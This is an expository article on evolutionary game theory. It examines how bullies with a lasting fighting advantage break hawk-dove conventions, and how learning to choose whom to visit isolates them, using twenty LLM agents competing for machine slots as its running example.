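# Partner choice and dominance: can the ability to refuse bullies keep cooperation fair among unequal AI agents?

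## The contested-resource game and the ways of refusing a partner

In evolutionary game theory, partner choice means any power an agent has to influence whom it deals with. The field studies which behaviors persist in a population when successful ones spread by inheritance or learning. One of its oldest subjects is the contest over a resource, such as food or territory, and the same mathematics applies to software. Suppose twenty LLM agents (large language models that take multiple steps on someone's behalf, such as negotiating or buying) meet in pairs, day after day, to settle who gets the next slot on a machine. They could take turns, but suppose one runs on a far more capable model and gets the slot whenever it and another agent both press for it. That agent has no obvious reason to take turns. It is a bully, meaning that it fights in every role because an advantage it carries from one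 encounter to the next makes fighting worthwhile.

The usual evolutionary answer is that the other nineteen can form a coalition and punish, exile or kill the strong one. *Avoiding the Bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) points out that coalitions take coordination and communication, which depend on the stable cooperation that the bully threatens. The paper's simulations suggest a simpler remedy, in which agents learn whom to avoid. Whether this keeps dealings fair, and not just free of open conflict, depends on the details of the game and on what an agent may refuse.

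### Hawks and doves

Each contest is a hawk-dove game. Two agents move at the same time. Each can play hawk, which means fighting for the resource, or dove, which means sharing with another dove and giving way to a hawk. Write *hd* for the payoff to a hawk that meets a dove, *dh* for the payoff to a dove that meets a hawk, and *dd* and *hh* for the payoffs when both make the same move. Any payoffs in the following order make a hawk-dove game:

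*hd* > *dd* > *dh* > *hh*

Foley and colleagues work with the values 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

| Payoff to an agent that plays | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| hawk | 0 | 1 |
| dove | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The payoff of zero for a fight assumes that the two sides are evenly matched. A bully is a problem because it gets more than zero from a fight.

Between equals, the best reply is always the opposite of the other side's move. Against a dove, hawk earns 1 and dove only 0.6; against a hawk, dove earns 0.4 and hawk nothing. So a population of doves, each earning 0.6, is open to the first hawk that turns up, and a population of hawks, each earning 0, is open to the first dove. (In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cheating pays whatever the other player does.)

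With nothing to tell the two sides of a contest apart, the population drifts to a mixture. Let *p* be the chance that an opponent plays hawk. The expected payoffs are then:

- hawk: 0 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*
- dove: 0.4*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 − 0.2*p*

Hawks and doves have equal average payoffs at *p* = 0.5. Away from that point, whichever strategy is rarer has the higher payoff and spreads. At this mixed equilibrium, every agent averages 0.5 and a quarter of all encounters are fights. Agents would average 0.6 if they all shared, but hawks would then spread.

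The biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) reached the same kind of result with different payoffs in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. In their model, winning the prize adds *V* to an animal's payoff and being injured subtracts *D*. They found that animals should escalate with probability *V*/*D* when *V* is less than *D*, and always escalate when *V* is greater. The mixture can arise because each animal varies its behaviour, or because some animals are always hawks and the rest always doves.

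### Conventions

Agents can earn more if they base their choices on a cue that both can see. For example, if one agent in every encounter is the host and the other the visitor, and hosts play hawk while visitors play dove, the host earns 1 and the visitor 0.4. An agent that spends half its encounters in each role averages 0.7, compared with 0.5 in the mixed equilibrium.

The convention's average payoff is also above the 0.6 that each agent would get if everyone shared, but only because the payoffs used here give a hawk and a dove 1.4 between them and two doves only 1.2. In Maynard Smith and Parker's version, the side that gives way gets nothing and two doves split the prize, so a convention pays exactly as much as sharing would, and its advantage is that it lasts.

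The rule that the host fights and the visitor gives way lasts because neither gains by breaking it alone. A visitor who expects a hawk earns 0.4 by giving way and 0 by fighting. A host who expects a dove earns 1 by fighting and 0.6 by sharing. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a term that goes back to the economist Robert Aumann. In such an equilibrium, players base their moves on a signal they observe, and none does better by ignoring it. Here, a convention means a self-enforcing rule of this kind that uses a cue to decide who gives way.

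Almost any cue that distinguishes two players can settle which role each one takes. Herrmann and Skyrms (2025), in *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions*, discuss the philosopher David Lewis's example of an Ohio town where local telephone calls cut out after three minutes. The original caller rang back while the other person waited. Lewis remarked that the called party, or the older of the two, might as well have been the one to ring back. The theorist Ilan Eshel observed that giving priority to whoever has the longer thumb would prevent fights as efficiently as giving it to the owner.

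Because these rules are arbitrary, each has an opposite. Under the ownership convention, hosts play hawk and visitors play dove, a strategy biologists call "bourgeois". The host-guest convention reverses these roles. Biologists call it "paradoxical" because one rarely sees an animal give up its territory to whoever walks in.

The evidence is mixed on which of the two rules to expect. Animals mostly respect ownership, and so did the people in a laboratory experiment described in *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020), where possession gave rise to the ownership convention and never to its opposite. But in the simulations in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018), the two rules emerged equally often when agents met at random, and the host-guest rule emerged far more often once agents learned whom to visit. *Convention and the Origins of Ownership*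 (Smead and Forber, 2020) partly reconciles these findings. When the stakes are high, ownership predominates, but it is then less of a convention because the value of the resource drives the outcome. These studies don't settle what a population of software agents would learn, but the answer may not matter much for fairness, since both rules give 1 to one role and 0.4 to the other.

How often each agent holds the favoured role does matter. An agent that holds it in a share *q* of its encounters averages 0.4 + 0.6*q*, which is 0.7 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.4 at *q* = 0. Any agent with *q* below one sixth would be better off in the brawling population, which has no convention. Maynard Smith and Parker explicitly exclude this problem by assuming that the genes that fix an animal's strategy are independent of those that affect its role, so members of a stable population win half their contests.

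The biologist Alan Grafen thought that the assumption left out something important. In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) imagines a species in which territories last a long time, vacancies are rare and nobody breeds without a territory. An intruder that respects ownership will probably never breed, so it has almost nothing to lose by fighting, even if it dies. It therefore fights. Grafen calls a cue divisive if respecting it creates a class of individuals who, from some point in their lives, will always lose. Body size among adults is divisive, and so is priority for the younger animal, because an animal that loses priority as it ages can't regain it. Priority for the older animal isn't divisive, because young animals can expect to gain priority as they age.

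In the table's terms, Grafen's intruder is an agent for whom *dh* has fallen to the level of *hh*. While giving way still earns 0.4 and a lost fight earns 0, a permanent loser does best to keep giving way, so the rule is stable even though it is unfair. The rule breaks down only when giving way is worth about as little as losing a fight.

Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, checked the argument in a model where the value of a territory and the harm from fighting depend on how the rest of the population behaves. They found Grafen's desperadoes in populations where intruders die young, seldom come across a territory, and face long-lived owners. Full respect for ownership can be stable where fights are dangerous and owners die often enough to leave vacancies. Whether Grafen is right therefore seems to depend on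 how good the loser's other prospects are. If software agents settle contests by who asked first, the winner can change from one contest to the next, but if they settle them by who runs the stronger model, the same agent keeps winning, at least until the next upgrade.

### Few fights, a stable convention, equal payoffs

Equal earnings and a convention are separate results. At the mixed equilibrium, all agents earn the same on average, but they have no convention and one encounter in four is a fight.

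Dominance is easy to mistake for successful cooperation. *Dominance, sharing, and assessment in an iterated Hawk–Dove game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2020) simulated pairs of animals that met repeatedly, with one more likely to win a fight. Sharing was stable only if fights did little harm and the two animals were close in strength. In most other situations the stable outcome was dominance, with the stronger animal always playing hawk and the weaker one always playing dove. When the animals could not judge each other's strength in advance, the most successful strategies were to fight for a limited period to find out, then stop.

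With the payoffs in the table, one agent in such a pair would earn 1 and the other 0.4 in every round. The two would never fight, and their total of 1.4 would match that of a pair that swaps roles. An observer would therefore have to look at what each agent earns, not just at the number of fights or the total welfare, to tell a bullied agent from one that gets its turn.

A convention that everybody follows does not guarantee equal incomes either. In Foley and colleagues' model of bullying, each agent pays one visit per round but may host any number of the others, or none. Under the host-guest rule, popular agents earn more even though every guest takes the larger share. An agent without visitors earns 1 in a round, while an agent with three visitors earns 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2. The 2021 paper therefore reports fights, adherence to the convention and inequality as separate outcomes.

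### Avoiding, rejecting and leaving

"Partner choice" covers several abilities, and the models differ in which ones agents have. An agent can avoid another by not approaching it, reject another by turning down its approach or offer, or leave by ending a relationship that has already begun.

The agents in Foley and colleagues' simulations choose whom to visit but not who visits them, so they can avoid bullies only when visiting. This choice helps visitors a good deal, because visiting a host that plays dove earns 1, while giving way to a host that bullies earns 0.4. Since an agent has to visit somebody anyway, it loses nothing by switching hosts. A host visited by a bully gets 0.4 by giving way. If it could refuse the visit, it would get nothing, because refused visits are not replaced in this model.

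The power to reject is therefore useful only if the agent has a better alternative. An agent's outside option is what it can expect to get if it refuses the present deal, and its switching cost is the time or payoff it loses by finding another partner. Suppose an agent can handle only one encounter at a time, and could replace the bully with a partner who takes turns, for an average payoff of 0.7. Then the agent does better by refusing the bully as long as the switching cost is below 0.3. If the switching cost is higher, the agent should accept the bully and give way, so being able to refuse doesn't help it.

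Some models let players both choose and refuse partners. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners*, Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion built a population of artificial players that keep a running estimate of each partner's worth. The players use these estimates to make offers to a few favourites and to turn down offers from others.

An agent that leaves a partner has often taken at least one bad payoff first. The option to leave also lets a player escape a partner's punishment as easily as a partner's cheating, which makes it harder for partners to discipline each other. Even so, in the simulations of *Repeated games with partner choice*, average cooperation was substantially higher with the option to leave than without it, partly because cooperators ended up together. Those simulations used the prisoner's dilemma, which in its standard form has no stronger side, so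 the result doesn't carry over directly to a partner who wins every fight.

Much of the theory of partner choice comes from work on biological markets. In most earlier models of cooperation, two partners were stuck with each other and the question was how one could stop the other from cheating. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, call these "partner control models without outside options". Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological Markets*, focused instead on comparison between partners. They imagine a snake whose eggs need shade and a bird that can provide it by growing a long tail, which burdens the bird. A single bird grows a short tail, because the snake is better off accepting any bird than none, but two birds competing for one nest both grow long tails. If comparing partners takes a lot of effort, a second outcome can also be stable, in which the choosers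 take what comes and the suppliers offer little. But Noë and Hammerstein restricted their theory to goods that nobody can take by force, so it does not cover a hawk-dove contest, where a bully can play hawk without outbidding anyone and the host's best reply is to give way.

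## How a lasting advantage breaks a convention under random pairing

A convention holds as long as no agent gains by breaking it alone. Between equals, no agent gains, because a fight earns both sides nothing. Foley and colleagues change only the payoff from fighting. They give each of *N* agents a fixed rank, from 1 for the strongest to *N* for the weakest. When two agents both play hawk, the higher-ranked one receives *f* and the other receives 0, however close their ranks are. *f* ranges from 0, where rank makes no difference, to 1, where the stronger agent earns as much from a fight as from an opponent that gives way.

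In the simplest version of the model, agents can't choose their partners. Each agent visits one random other agent per round, so it also hosts one visit on average. Agents can't see each other's ranks and know only whether they are host or visitor. They learn by reinforcement, so the more a move has earned in a role, the more often an agent repeats it in that role. The researchers ran each simulation for a million rounds, usually with twenty agents, and averaged their results over 200 runs.

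### When fighting always pays

An agent of rank *i* outranks *N* − *i* of the *N* − 1 others. Its chance of outranking a random partner is therefore

*R* = 1 − (*i* − 1)/(*N* − 1)

Dove earns the same average payoff as it does between equals. Hawk now earns 1 − *p* + *p* × *R* × *f*, where *p* is the chance that the partner plays hawk.

Against a dove, hawk is the better move for everybody, whatever their rank. The agent's choice therefore turns on what it can get from a partner that plays hawk, which is *R* × *f* on average if it fights back and *dh* (here 0.4) if it gives way. Once *R* × *f* exceeds *dh*, hawk is better no matter what the partner does, and the agent has no reason to look at the cue. Setting *R* × *f* equal to *dh* and solving for the rank gives the threshold

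*i*ₜ = (1 − *dh*/*f*)(*N* − 1) + 1

Every agent ranked higher than this does best as a bully. For twenty agents and *dh* = 0.4, the formula gives:

| Stronger side's payoff from a fight (*f*) | Threshold rank | Agents for whom hawk is always best |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | below 1 | none |
| 0.4 | 1 | only the top agent, which is exactly at the threshold |
| 0.6 | 7.3 | 7 |
| 0.76 | 10 | 10, with the tenth exactly at the threshold |
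| 1 | 12.4 | 12 |

The first bully appears at *f* = *dh* in a population of any size. The top agent wins every fight, so it only compares the payoff from winning with the payoff from giving way. The yielding side's payoff therefore matters as much as the winner's. If *dh* were 0.5 instead of 0.4, there would be four bullies at *f* = 0.6 instead of seven.

### From a few bullies to two classes

Suppose the population has settled on the host-guest convention. At *f* = 0.6, the other thirteen agents still follow it, including the lowest-ranked agent, which loses every fight. Most hosts play dove because their visitors play hawk and often outrank them, so even the weakest agent usually gets its way when it visits.

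Fights are common, though. Every visitor plays hawk, so a fight breaks out whenever the host is a bully, which should happen in 35% of encounters. In the simulations at this value of *f*, Foley and colleagues found that 31% of interactions were fights, compared with 25% among evenly matched agents with no convention.

The bullies themselves gain surprisingly little. If everyone kept to the convention, each agent would average 0.7. With seven bullies, the averages work out as follows:

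| Rank | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.55 |
| 8 to 20 | 0.52 |

Only the top two agents are better off than they would be if everyone followed the rule. The other five bullies are worse off, but none of them would do better by stopping while the others continued. The seventh, for example, earns 0.41 on average by fighting its visitors and would earn 0.40 by giving way.

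As *f* rises further, more agents become bullies, and the agents below them eventually do better by abandoning the convention. A low-ranked visitor that plays hawk earns 1 from an ordinary host and 0 from a bully. If it plays dove, it earns 0.6 from an ordinary host and 0.4 from a bully. It should therefore stop playing hawk once more than half of its 19 possible hosts are bullies, which happens when the tenth bully appears at *f* = 0.76.

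The remaining agents all reach this point together, because every bully outranks all of them and the eleventh-ranked agent has no better chance against a bully than the twentieth. Once they all play dove as visitors as well as hosts, no agent follows the convention. The top half of the population always plays hawk, and the bottom half always plays dove.

The result is the same even mixture of hawks and doves that evenly matched agents reach without a convention, except that rank now determines which agents are hawks. About 24% of encounters are fights, and a dove's average payoff is 0.49.

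In the simulations, the convention broke down near *f* = 0.7, slightly earlier than the calculation suggests. Foley and colleagues note that how agents learn affects the outcome near the threshold. At *f* = 0.7 the formula already gives nine bullies, so a little noise in the learning could plausibly lead the rest to bully too. When the researchers let agents choose whom to visit, this second breakdown never occurred, even with very large differences in power.

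### When both sides know who is stronger

The fights in this model happen partly because agents don't know whom they are up against. Maynard Smith and Parker worked out what should happen when both sides do know. Suppose the stronger animal wins a fight with probability *x*. As before, the prize is worth *V* and an injury costs *D*. The weaker animal can expect (1 − *x*)*V* − *xD* from fighting and nothing from retreating, so it should retreat if

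*D*/*V* > (1 − *x*)/*x*

If the stronger animal wins three fights in four, the weaker one should retreat whenever the harm from an injury is more than a third of the value of the prize. If the harm is less than that, both should fight.

Most conventions have an opposite that works equally well, but a rule based on strength usually doesn't. The stronger animal should give way only if *D*/*V* is greater than *x*/(1 − *x*). In the same example, the harm from an injury would have to be more than three times the value of the prize. The required harm grows without limit as the stronger side's victory becomes certain. Maynard Smith and Parker also doubted that a population would often arrive at this "paradoxical" rule in nature.

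If the twenty agents could see each other's ranks and the lower-ranked agent in each pair always gave way, there would be no fights, and the average payoff would be 0.7, the same as under the host-guest convention. But payoffs would be unequal. An agent would earn 0.4 + 0.6*R*, which is 1 for the top agent and 0.4 for the bottom one. The four lowest-ranked agents would do better in a population of equals that had no convention and fought a quarter of the time.

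Animals that can't see who is stronger may have to fight to find out. Maynard Smith and Parker imagine two rams butting heads over a prize worth 10, where losing successive rounds subtracts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 from a ram's payoff. If the stronger ram always wins, the loser of the first round should leave at once. If the stronger ram wins 70% of rounds, the stable strategy is to stay until losing the third round. When the rams are evenly matched, 28% leave after losing the first round and 72% hold out until the fourth. Smaller differences in strength therefore take longer and more damaging fights to establish.

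Later work, including Peter Hammerstein's *The role of asymmetries in animal contests* (1981), built on these contests. Foley and colleagues point out that such models allowed for unequal power but not partner choice, and treated each animal's advantage as fixed.

### When the losers stop giving way

In Foley and colleagues' simulations, the permanent losers end up as doves. The "desperados" that Grafen described fight instead, because giving way gets them almost nothing. The formula for the threshold rank covers both cases. At *f* = 0.6, reducing *dh* from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the number of agents for whom hawk is always best from seven to sixteen. At *dh* = 0, every agent with any chance of winning should fight.

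Grafen argues that respect for ownership makes giving way worthless, and that the incentive to break the rule grows as a population follows it more consistently. If everyone respects ownership, the winner of a territory can expect to keep it for a long time, so winning is worth more. A loser can expect to go without for just as long, so it risks less by fighting. Where territories change hands often, a loser may soon own one and therefore has a reason to stay alive.

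Being stronger doesn't fully protect an owner either. Grafen notes that an intruder with no other prospect of breeding will fight even if its chance of winning is small. The owner then has to fight, even if it can show that it would win.

The argument applies only to contests that matter a great deal to the loser. A male lion can give way over one female because there will be others. Speckled wood butterflies compete for sunlit patches of forest floor that may be in shade two hours later, so a butterfly that gives way soon has another chance.

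Observers can't easily tell how common desperados are. A non-owner looking for a territory may test many owners, back off from most of them and finally attack the weakest. An observer would record many apparent cases of respect for ownership and one serious fight. Kokko and colleagues reviewed experiments on whether owners need to be stronger for others to respect their ownership, and found the results inconclusive. The experiments often could not separate how motivated an animal was to fight from how the contest turned out.

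The loser's fallback would probably matter in the same way among software agents. An agent that always waits for the machine but still finishes its work has a reason to keep waiting, but one that misses every deadline by waiting loses little by contesting every slot.

### Repeated encounters

So far the weaker side has had no way to punish a particular opponent for playing hawk. If the same two agents meet repeatedly, the weaker one can share for as long as its partner shares and fight back when it doesn't. Hall and colleagues tested this by having sixteen strategies compete in contests of 1,000 rounds. The prize was worth 1, and two doves split it equally. A fight subtracted 0.1 from the winner's payoff and 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2 from the loser's, depending on the tournament. The stronger animal's chance of winning stayed the same throughout a contest, and some strategies could take it into account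 from the start.

Only one strategy was stable on its own at all three costs. An animal using it plays tit for tat, which means sharing at first and then copying the partner's last move, if two conditions hold: both animals would gain something from a fight, and its own expected gain is less than half the prize. Otherwise the stronger animal plays hawk and the weaker one dove. When both animals use this strategy, the outcome depends on how often the stronger one wins:

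| Cost of losing a fight | They share | They keep fighting | The stronger one dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | if it wins up to 64% of fights | 64% to 82% | above 82% |
| 0.6 | up to 60% | never | above 60% |
| 1.2 | never | never | always |

The threat to fight back works only if the stronger animal would get less from fighting than the half it gets by sharing. Suppose losing costs 0.2 and the stronger animal wins 70% of the time. It can expect 0.57 from each fight, so it has no reason to share. The weaker animal can expect 0.13, which is better than getting nothing by giving way, so it fights too. It shares in the first round, as tit for tat requires, and the two fight in every round after that.

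More dangerous fights help the stronger side here, instead of making both sides more willing to share. When a defeat subtracts 1.2 from the loser's payoff, even an animal that wins 45% of its fights loses 0.26 per fight on average. It does better to give way, so its partner can take the whole prize every time.

Hall and colleagues also ran tournaments in which animals didn't know their own strength, and strong animals were sometimes held back in these. In a population where each animal shares until its partner attacks and fights from then on, an animal that starts fights to test its strength is likely to do badly, even if it is quite strong. This protection may not last, because animals that always play dove do just as well in such a population. Their numbers can grow by chance, and they never retaliate.

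Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, studied a different kind of power. Their powerful agents aren't better fighters. They are agents whose help is worth more. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, either player can pay a cost *c* to help the other. Help from the high-power player is worth (1 + α)*b*, and help from the low-power player is worth (1 − α)*b*, so α measures how unequal they are. Each agent either plays tit for tat or never helps. If *w* is the chance that the two will meet for another round, mutual help is stable when

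*w* > *c*/((1 − α)*b*)

The right-hand side is the powerful player's cost divided by what it gets back. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.4, equal players need a 40% chance of meeting again. At α = 0.5 they need an 80% chance, and at α = 0.6 or above no chance is high enough. The powerful player is the one who stops cooperating, because its partner has too little to offer in return.

Colnaghi and colleagues then studied the snowdrift game, in which two people are stuck behind a snowdrift and each would prefer the other to do the digging. The payoffs are ranked as in the hawk-dove game, with digging as dove and leaving the work to the other as hawk. In this model, an agent's power changed from one interaction to the next, and agents could treat equal, stronger and weaker partners differently. When the chance of meeting again was low to moderate, the most successful strategy was to play tit for tat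 with equal and stronger partners and exploit weaker ones. At higher chances, tit for tat with everybody did best. In both games, cooperation became less common as power became more unequal.

The snowdrift result may overstate how well the weaker side does. It assumes that an agent that does all the digging today can expect to be the powerful one on another day, when someone else will dig for it. If the advantage is lasting, the weaker agent never gets a turn as the powerful one.

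The experiments with people that Colnaghi and colleagues review mostly agree with the model. People cooperate less in prisoner's dilemmas with unequal payoffs, and those with less to gain from cooperation are more tempted to defect. But the kind of power seems to matter. Unequal power to punish increased cooperation in an experiment where players could choose how much to contribute, but not in one where they could only cooperate or defect.

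Hall and colleagues' animals and Colnaghi and colleagues' agents can respond to bad treatment only by retaliating against the same partner, not by switching to another.

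## Choosing whom to approach: how bullies become isolated

Agents that can choose whom to approach can respond to a bully by approaching someone else instead of fighting back. This is a mild form of partner choice, since agents still can't control who approaches them. Foley and colleagues studied it in their 2018 model, where no agent had a lasting advantage, and added ranks in 2021. The 2018 results matter for bullying because choosing whom to approach changes which convention a population of equals adopts, and that convention later holds up against stronger agents.

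### Why visitors get their way

In the 2018 model, each agent visits one other agent per round and learns separately how to behave as a host and as a visitor. It also learns whom to visit, and the more it has earned from visiting a host, the more likely it is to return. It learns nothing about whom to visit from the visits it receives.

Suppose one host happens to play dove a little more often than the rest. Its visitors do better than visitors elsewhere, especially if they play hawk, so they come back and play hawk again. Dove is the best reply to a hawk, so the host plays dove even more often. Visitors to a host that leans towards hawk do badly and stop coming, so that host has few chances to teach anyone to give way. Most visits therefore take place at dove hosts, where visitors learn to play hawk.

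If this process goes far enough, all the other agents visit a single dove host, or hub. With twenty agents and the payoffs used so far (1 for a hawk that meets a dove, 0.4 for the dove), the hub would earn 19 × 0.4 = 7.6 per round from its guests, while each guest would earn 1 from its visit. The hub would earn far more than any other agent, even though it gives way in all these encounters.

The hub also has to visit other agents. If it finds another host that plays dove, it keeps going back and learns to play hawk there. It now follows the host-guest convention, playing dove as a host and hawk as a visitor, and the rest of the population soon learns to do the same. Once most hosts play dove, visitors have no reason to prefer the hub, and visits spread out again. Foley and colleagues found that this last step depends on agents making occasional random mistakes. Without mistakes, populations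 usually got stuck with a few hubs following the convention among themselves while everyone else played hawk in both roles and visited the hubs.

The ownership convention has no such route. Foley and colleagues explain that it typically emerges only if visits stay evenly spread the whole time the agents are learning. Across the full range of payoffs that make a hawk-dove game, the host-guest rule was by far the most common outcome. It often won even when they changed the payoffs to make ownership better for everyone, and lost only when this bias was very strong. Populations of 20 and 2,000 behaved similarly.

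These results cast some doubt on the idea that animals and people respect ownership merely as a convention. In *Convention and the Origins of Ownership*, Smead and Forber conclude that if ownership were merely a convention, it should be rarer than it seems to be. They argue that a norm of ownership can have non-conventional origins.

The 2018 model leaves out contests where giving way is ruinous. An agent that gives up a territory either keeps its place or easily finds another, and no agent dies or loses every chance to mate by conceding too often. Grafen's desperate intruders do face such losses. The host-guest result therefore applies to contests where another prize will soon be available, such as the next slot on a shared machine.

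### How the agents learn

The 2021 model keeps this set-up and gives each agent a rank. Each agent keeps a number, or weight, for every option it has: one for each of the 19 possible hosts, two for its moves as a visitor and two for its moves as a host. All of them start at 1. A round has four steps:

1. Each agent picks a host. Its chance of picking a particular one is that host's weight divided by the sum of all 19.
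2. The visitor and the host each pick hawk or dove in the same way, using their weights for that role.
3. Both collect their payoffs. If they fight, the higher-ranked agent gets *f* and the other gets 0.
4. Every agent updates its weights.

The update rule for each weight *w* is

*w*′ = (1 − δ)*w* + π

where π is the payoff if the agent chose that option this round, and 0 if it didn't. Foley and colleagues set δ to 0.01, so every weight shrinks by 1% per round and a payoff loses half its influence in about 69 rounds. Visitors update their weights for hosts as well as for moves, but hosts update only their moves. In every choice, an agent also has a small chance of ignoring its weights and picking at random. The numbers of agents, rounds and runs were the same as under random pairing.

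In the first round, an agent has a 5.3% chance of picking any given host. What happens on the visit changes its chance of going back to that host in the next round (leaving random picks aside):

| What happens on the visit | Visitor's payoff | Host's new weight | Chance of going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor plays hawk, host plays dove | 1 | 1.99 | 10.0% |
| Visitor gives way to a hawk | 0.4 | 1.39 | 7.2% |
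| Visitor fights and loses | 0 | 0.99 | 5.3% |

No payoff is negative, so a single visit never makes an agent less likely to return. Giving way to a bully makes an agent slightly more likely to visit it again. The bully loses its visitors only because they earn more from other hosts. Agents in this model therefore learn to avoid bullies only if there are better hosts and each agent makes enough visits to find them.

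Agents need to recognise the hosts they have dealt with before, because a bully that could change its name would be treated as a new host. They don't need to know anyone's rank, share their experiences or agree on a plan.

### Bullies without visitors

When ranks were fixed for the whole simulation, the first bully appeared at the same point as under random pairing, when *f* reached *dh*, the payoff for giving way to a hawk. But beyond that point the convention never collapsed, even at *f* = 1, and the population always settled on the host-guest rule.

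The convention survives because agents learn to visit hosts they outrank. A host's rank makes no difference to the visitor as long as the host plays dove. But hosts sometimes play hawk by mistake or while still learning, and then a visitor stronger than the host gets *f* and a weaker one gets nothing, so visitors do slightly better with hosts they outrank. At *f* = 0.7 and above, Foley and colleagues found that each agent visited all the agents ranked below it about equally often, so the top agent visited all the others and had no visitors.

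This sorting removes most strong agents' reason to fight at home. Under random pairing, the fifth-ranked agent outranks 15 of its 19 possible visitors, so it wins most of its fights as a host. With partner choice, weaker agents stay away from it, and its regular visitors are the four agents above it. It would lose to all four, so it does better to play dove, even at *f* = 1.

Partner choice therefore reduces the number of bullies. At *f* = 0.7, the threshold formula gives nine bullies under random pairing. In the simulations with partner choice, about 20% of agents (four out of twenty) always played hawk, the highest share at any *f*. An agent counted as always playing hawk if it did so at least 80% of the time in both roles. At *f* = 0.9, the formula gives eleven bullies, while the simulations had about three. So beyond a certain point, a larger advantage meant fewer bullies. Foley and colleagues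 suggest that when the rewards of fighting are very high, strong agents' early aggression puts off weaker visitors, which leaves the hosts just below the top with a higher share of hawks among their visitors.

The ownership rule can't survive in this population because it needs every visitor to give way, and even the second-lowest agent can visit the lowest one, fight and win. Foley and colleagues therefore ask whether the host-guest rule counts as a convention, since some definitions require a workable alternative. The host-guest rule is still self-enforcing and uses a cue to decide who gives way.

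To see how isolation affects earnings, suppose an idealised round in which the top agent is the only bully, nobody visits it and nobody makes a mistake. Each of the twenty agents makes one visit, plays hawk and earns 1. Each visit also earns the host 0.4, so the other 19 agents share a total of 8, or 0.42 each on average. The table compares this round with two earlier cases. Its figures are totals per round, so they are about twice the averages per encounter given for random pairing.

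| | Top agent | Average of the other 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the convention | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Random pairing, *f* = 0.6, seven bullies | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Partner choice, one bully without visitors | 1.00 | 1.42 |

The top agent earns about a third more than the others under random pairing, but about 30% less once they can avoid it.

The other 19 don't share the gain equally. If every agent visits those ranked below it equally often, the agents near the bottom have the most visitors:

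| Rank | Visitors per round | Total payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 1.25 |
| 15 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 3.55 | 2.42 |

The visitor counts exclude the bottom agent's own visit, since it has nobody below it to visit, but its total includes the 1 it earns from that visit. The simulations at *f* = 0.6 produced the same order, with the lowest-ranked agent earning the most and the second-lowest the next most. However, Foley and colleagues report in their supplement that low-ranked agents' earnings varied a lot from run to run. Partner choice reduced inequality compared with random pairing, but the remaining inequality favoured low-ranked agents.

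In their abstract, Foley and colleagues write that with partner choice "the competitive hierarchy never forms", but in the results they write that one does. The two statements are consistent if they refer to different hierarchies. Partner choice prevents the split into hawks above and doves below that develops under random pairing. The hierarchy that does form is in who visits whom, with agents visiting those below them and avoiding those above. It helps to keep the convention in place, and the agents at the bottom earn the most.

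### What staying away can't prevent

Under the host-guest rule, everyone plays hawk when visiting, so a bully differs from the others only in how it behaves at home. Avoiding a bully doesn't stop it from visiting others and taking the full prize from every host it visits, because hosts can't turn it away.

An isolated bully loses only what it would have earned as a host, which averages *dh* per round under the convention. That loss is substantial when *dh* is 0.4. When *dh* is 0.1, the loss is small, because the bully would still earn 1.0 while the others averaged about 1.11. The first bully also appears when *f* reaches *dh*. So when agents gain little by giving way, a smaller advantage is enough to make an agent a bully, and the bully loses less when others avoid it.

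How well the weakest agents do also depends on *dh*. The bottom agent comes out ahead because it gets three or four guests per round and earns 0.4 from each. If hosting a hawk lowered the host's payoff, the same pattern of visits would have every stronger agent gaining at the weakest one's expense. With *dh* at −0.2, for example, and fights worse still, the top agent would earn 1 per round and the bottom agent 0.29. The bottom agent would then benefit from refusing its visitors, which the model doesn't allow.

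Two other assumptions protect the hosts. Each agent makes one visit per round, and a host can receive any number of guests without running out of prizes. A bully that could make five visits per round would earn 5. If each host also had only one prize per round, the bully would take those prizes from other visitors. Animals can only be in one place at a time, but a software agent can send many requests at once, so a market of such agents might need a limit on requests to get the same result.

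The top agent doesn't learn to stop bullying when it becomes isolated, either. Whenever it does have a visitor, it gets at least *f* from playing hawk and usually 0.4 from playing dove. It learns from the payoff of each visit, but not from the visits that no longer happen. An agent that planned ahead could work out that playing dove at home would bring back guests worth about 0.4 per round. LLM agents may well be capable of this, and if so, they would bully less at home than the simulated agents do. They might also look for ways to stop others from going elsewhere. Foley and colleagues assume that bullies can't "create general obstacles" of that kind.

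How fast agents learn whom to approach seems to matter little. Foley and colleagues slowed this learning by multiplying each payoff by a small factor before adding it to the host's weight. With very slow learning at *f* = 0.7, about 98% of interactions still followed the host-guest rule. The rule survived even when the factor was 0.00001, and they conclude that very slow learning is enough to isolate bullies.

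But this test is weaker than it sounds, because the smaller payoffs slow agents down only at the start. Old weights still fade by 1% per round, so after roughly a thousand of the simulation's million rounds, the starting weights have shrunk so much that even tiny payoffs outweigh them. From then on, agents choose hosts as quickly as before, because only the ratios between weights matter. Making agents forget more slowly is a harder test, which Foley and colleagues ran in the version of the model where ranks can change.

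### When rank depends on earnings

In that version, Foley and colleagues re-rank the agents every 1,000 rounds by their accumulated payoffs, so the richest agent becomes the strongest. Ranks stay the same when *f* is less than *dh*, but above that threshold agents go through a cycle.

An agent that plays dove at home attracts many visitors, grows rich and rises in rank. When it occasionally plays hawk at home by mistake, it now wins the fights, so it learns to play hawk there. Its visitors lose these fights and learn to go elsewhere. Without their payments, it falls behind, drops in rank and begins to lose fights, so it goes back to playing dove at home. Visitors return and the cycle starts again. As a visitor, the agent plays hawk almost every time throughout the cycle.

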